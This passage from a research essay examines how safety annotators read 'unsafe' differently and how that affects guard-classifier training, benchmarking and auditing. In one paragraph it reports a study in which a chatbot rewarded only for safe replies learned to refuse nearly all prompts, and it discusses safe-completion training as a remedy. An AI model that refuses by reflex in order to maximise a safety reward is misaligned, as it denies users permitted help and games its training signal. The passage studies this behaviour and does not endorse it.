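The reported average of 90.0 over seven test sets uses the better mode for each set. With a single mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 that a competitor, PolyGuard, achieves. The 90.0 is therefore realistic only for a user who knows in advance which standard applies.

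Rankings can also reverse between test sets. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared many classifiers. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had a much higher F1 score than xGuard on XSTest (0.93 against 0.47) but a lower one on BeaverTails (0.70 against 0.83). These test sets differ in content as well as in labelling, so different senses of "unsafe" are only one possible cause.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by keeping the items fixed and changing only the standard. The team graded items on five levels of severity and drew the line between safe and unsafe at three points. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts fell by 19.2% between the strict and the loose standard, even though the team tuned the model's cutoff for each standard.

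Part of this drop occurs because half the items are unsafe under the strict standard and only a quarter under the loose one. A classifier that caught 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones under both standards would fall from an F1 score of 0.84 to 0.76. The three standards differ only in strictness, so a single risk score with an adjustable cutoff can serve them all. It could not serve two senses of a label that each cover something the other leaves out.

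### Using the fitted model in training

Now suppose that a team has fitted an annotator model and found the two senses. It could train a classifier on several different targets. The table shows the score that a well-trained classifier would give a disputed conversation, if every conversation has tags from three randomly drawn annotators and the model has correctly estimated each annotator's sense:

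| Training target | Chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Majority tag | 24% |
| Share of "unsafe" votes | 32% |
| Fitted probability that the reply is harmful | 4% |
| Fitted probability that anything is harmful | 72% |
| Tags from reply-sense annotators only | 5% |
| Tags from conversation-sense annotators only | 95% |

The 72% is low because about a third of the conversations got no conversation-sense annotator, and the fitted model has little evidence about the request in those conversations. A classifier with a separate output for each group avoids this problem because each output learns from the conversations its group tagged and applies the pattern to the rest, but it has fewer tags to learn from.

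A simpler option is to keep one label per item and weight the item by the annotator model's confidence in that label. Suppose three annotators who apply "unsafe" to the whole conversation all give a conversation that tag. The fitted model then gives a probability near 1 that something in the conversation is harmful. But disputed conversations, in which the reply is safe and something else is harmful, outnumber harmful replies by three to two, so the probability that the reply is harmful is 40%. For a reply classifier, the weighted label would be "safe" with a weight of 0.6. This pushes the classifier towards "safe" for all such conversations, including the 40% with a harmful reply. Using 0.4 as the training target avoids this bias.

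The share of annotators who chose a category is the easiest probability to obtain. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier trained on these shares. In testing, a text counts as belonging to a category only if at least 60% of annotators chose it, but the classifier's cutoff is 50%. If 55% of annotators chose a category and the classifier predicted exactly 55%, the test would count that prediction as a false alarm.

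A vote share also omits the number of voters. One "unsafe" tag out of three and ten out of thirty both give 33%, but thirty votes are much better evidence. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, therefore trained an image model to predict a distribution over possible vote shares. With a uniform prior, the distribution in this example would have a standard deviation of 0.20 after three votes and 0.08 after thirty. Their method does not take into account who cast each vote, so it could not separate two senses of a label.

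Training on vote shares has worked well for other kinds of labels. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found that it matched or beat the accuracy of training on majority labels on three non-safety datasets. It also reduced a measure of the distance between predictions and annotators' votes by 32% on average. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that earlier studies of this kind lacked a systematic comparison with label smoothing, which moves every target slightly away from 0 and 1 and needs no extra labels.

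The closest test to safety labelling gave less encouraging results. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three classifiers on posts that three annotators had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. On posts where the annotators disagreed, the classifier trained on majority labels was 57.9% accurate, the one trained on vote shares was 57.7% accurate, and the one with a separate output for each annotator was 54.5% accurate. When the classifiers confused hate speech with offensive speech, their average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with vote shares and 0.50 with separate outputs.

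Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training recovers the disputed cases and that teams should change how they collect labels. But they averaged the annotators' separate outputs into one prediction and scored it against the majority label, so even predicting every minority view correctly would not have raised a classifier's score.

Models that learn from individual annotators can predict each annotator's labels more accurately than a model trained on majority labels, but this depends on their design. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on labels for the logical link between two sentences. With five possible labels, a model that learned a short numerical profile of each annotator was right 84% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on majority labels. With 17 labels, the figures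 were 44% and 28%. A model with a separate output layer for each annotator was less accurate than both, at 34% with five labels and 10% with 17.

A classifier with one output per sense would pool the tags of all annotators who share that sense, much as the classifiers for shades of "open" and "brown" did. Ivey and colleagues' classifiers with one output per demographic group had mixed results. None of these experiments inferred senses from safety tags and then trained a classifier on them, so how much a team would gain from doing so is uncertain.

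### Separate tags for request, reply and refusal

A team can avoid much of the problem by asking annotators separately whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the system refused. In the invented dataset, the tag applies in the reply sense if the annotator says the reply is harmful, and in the conversation sense if the annotator says either the request or the reply is harmful. Ghosh and colleagues' classifier already reports the safety of the user's message and the reply separately, and Qwen3Guard also reports refusals.

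An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows why the refusal tag is useful. The team trained a small chatbot with a reward for safe replies only. Without step-by-step reasoning, its refusal rate on a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate was 5.3%. One classifier rated 98.1% of the replies safe, up from 64.7% before training, while a second judge rated 86.5% safe, up from 47.5%. A single safe-or-unsafe tag could not support a reward that penalises refusals, because refusals and helpful safe answers would both count as "safe".

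OpenAI has moved its training from judging the request to judging the reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies the reply's safety by its helpfulness, so a refusal with useful alternatives can score higher than a bare one. In a comparison of two models that differed only in safety training, human reviewers rated 90% of replies safe for the model trained with this reward and 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the first model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the second model's 30% of the time.

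This is evidence that the switch to judging replies can work, but the new reward also changed how helpfulness counted, so the change in the label's meaning may not explain the whole improvement. Annotators still need to consider the request, because under OpenAI's policy the model should decline if a user states a plan to hurt someone, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The question about the reply should therefore be whether it is harmful as an answer to that request.

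The refusal question needs a definition too. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a warning followed by real instructions counts as "complied", and a reply that redirects the user counts as "refused". In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a reply is a refusal only if the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. A reply that redirects the user without saying this is therefore a refusal only under the first definition. Annotators can still be consistent. For example, two people who labelled 2,250 XSTest replies for refusal agreed on 97.9% of them.

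### An audit in six steps

Suppose a team has 20 annotators and suspects that "unsafe" has more than one sense. It could investigate as follows.

1. **Keep annotator identities.** The team stores an anonymous code for the annotator with every tag, along with the version of the instructions. For a language model, it also records the exact model and prompt. This needs no extra labels.

2. **Collect a shared block.** All 20 annotators tag the same 200 conversations. Agreement between a cross-sense pair then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is easily small enough to show the two groups. If three in ten people in the pool use the conversation sense, a random panel of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least three of them, the minimum for identifying the disputed class. For a panel of 12, the chance is only 75%. The block should include conversations that separate likely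 senses, such as refused requests and harmful replies to innocent questions.

3. **Fit competing models.** The team compares a standard Dawid-Skene model with versions that add item difficulty, an extra class or truth groups, and checks which best predicts tags it held back. An extra class may have nothing to do with a second sense. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that "ambiguous" safety labels for small language models' replies were concentrated on harder prompts and on poor or unintelligible replies.

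4. **Read the disputed items.** Two readers go through 60 disputed conversations and, to catch shared errors, 40 on which everyone agreed. They judge the request and the reply separately. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a review of 1,420 apparent classifier errors concluded that 51.5% were wrong labels, 45.6% were real errors and 2.9% were controversial. But the review used the classifier's own rules, so some of the "wrong" labels may have been right in another sense. It also covered only cases where the classifier and the label differed, so its corrections could only improve the classifier's score.

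5. **Relabel under revised wording.** All 20 annotators label those 100 conversations again, 15 with revised instructions and 5 with the old ones for comparison. The 15 also say whether the rule ought to cover each conversation.

6. **Report results by sense.** Two annotators answer the three questions about the request, the reply and the refusal for 1,000 test conversations. The team then publishes precision and recall for each sense. If 20% of the replies are harmful, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. At the 3.66% rate in Mishra and colleagues' data, it would be about 5 points, so the team should add more harmful replies to the test set. It can also test the classifier on standards it was not trained on, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) does for images.

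The cost is easiest to count in readings, where one reading is one annotator going through one conversation:

| Step | Calculation | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared block | 200 conversations × 20 annotators | 4,000 |
| Reading disputed and agreed items | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Relabelling | 100 × 20 | 2,000 |
| Test set | 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 8,200 |

Ding and colleagues report that their annotators labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch and 90 an hour when they corrected a language model's suggestions. At those speeds, the audit would take about 330 hours from scratch or 90 hours with suggestions. Labelling from scratch is safer for the shared block, because suggestions from one model could lead all the annotators to make the same mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues collected 86,736 annotations for AEGIS2.0, so an audit of this size would have added less than a tenth to their labelling.
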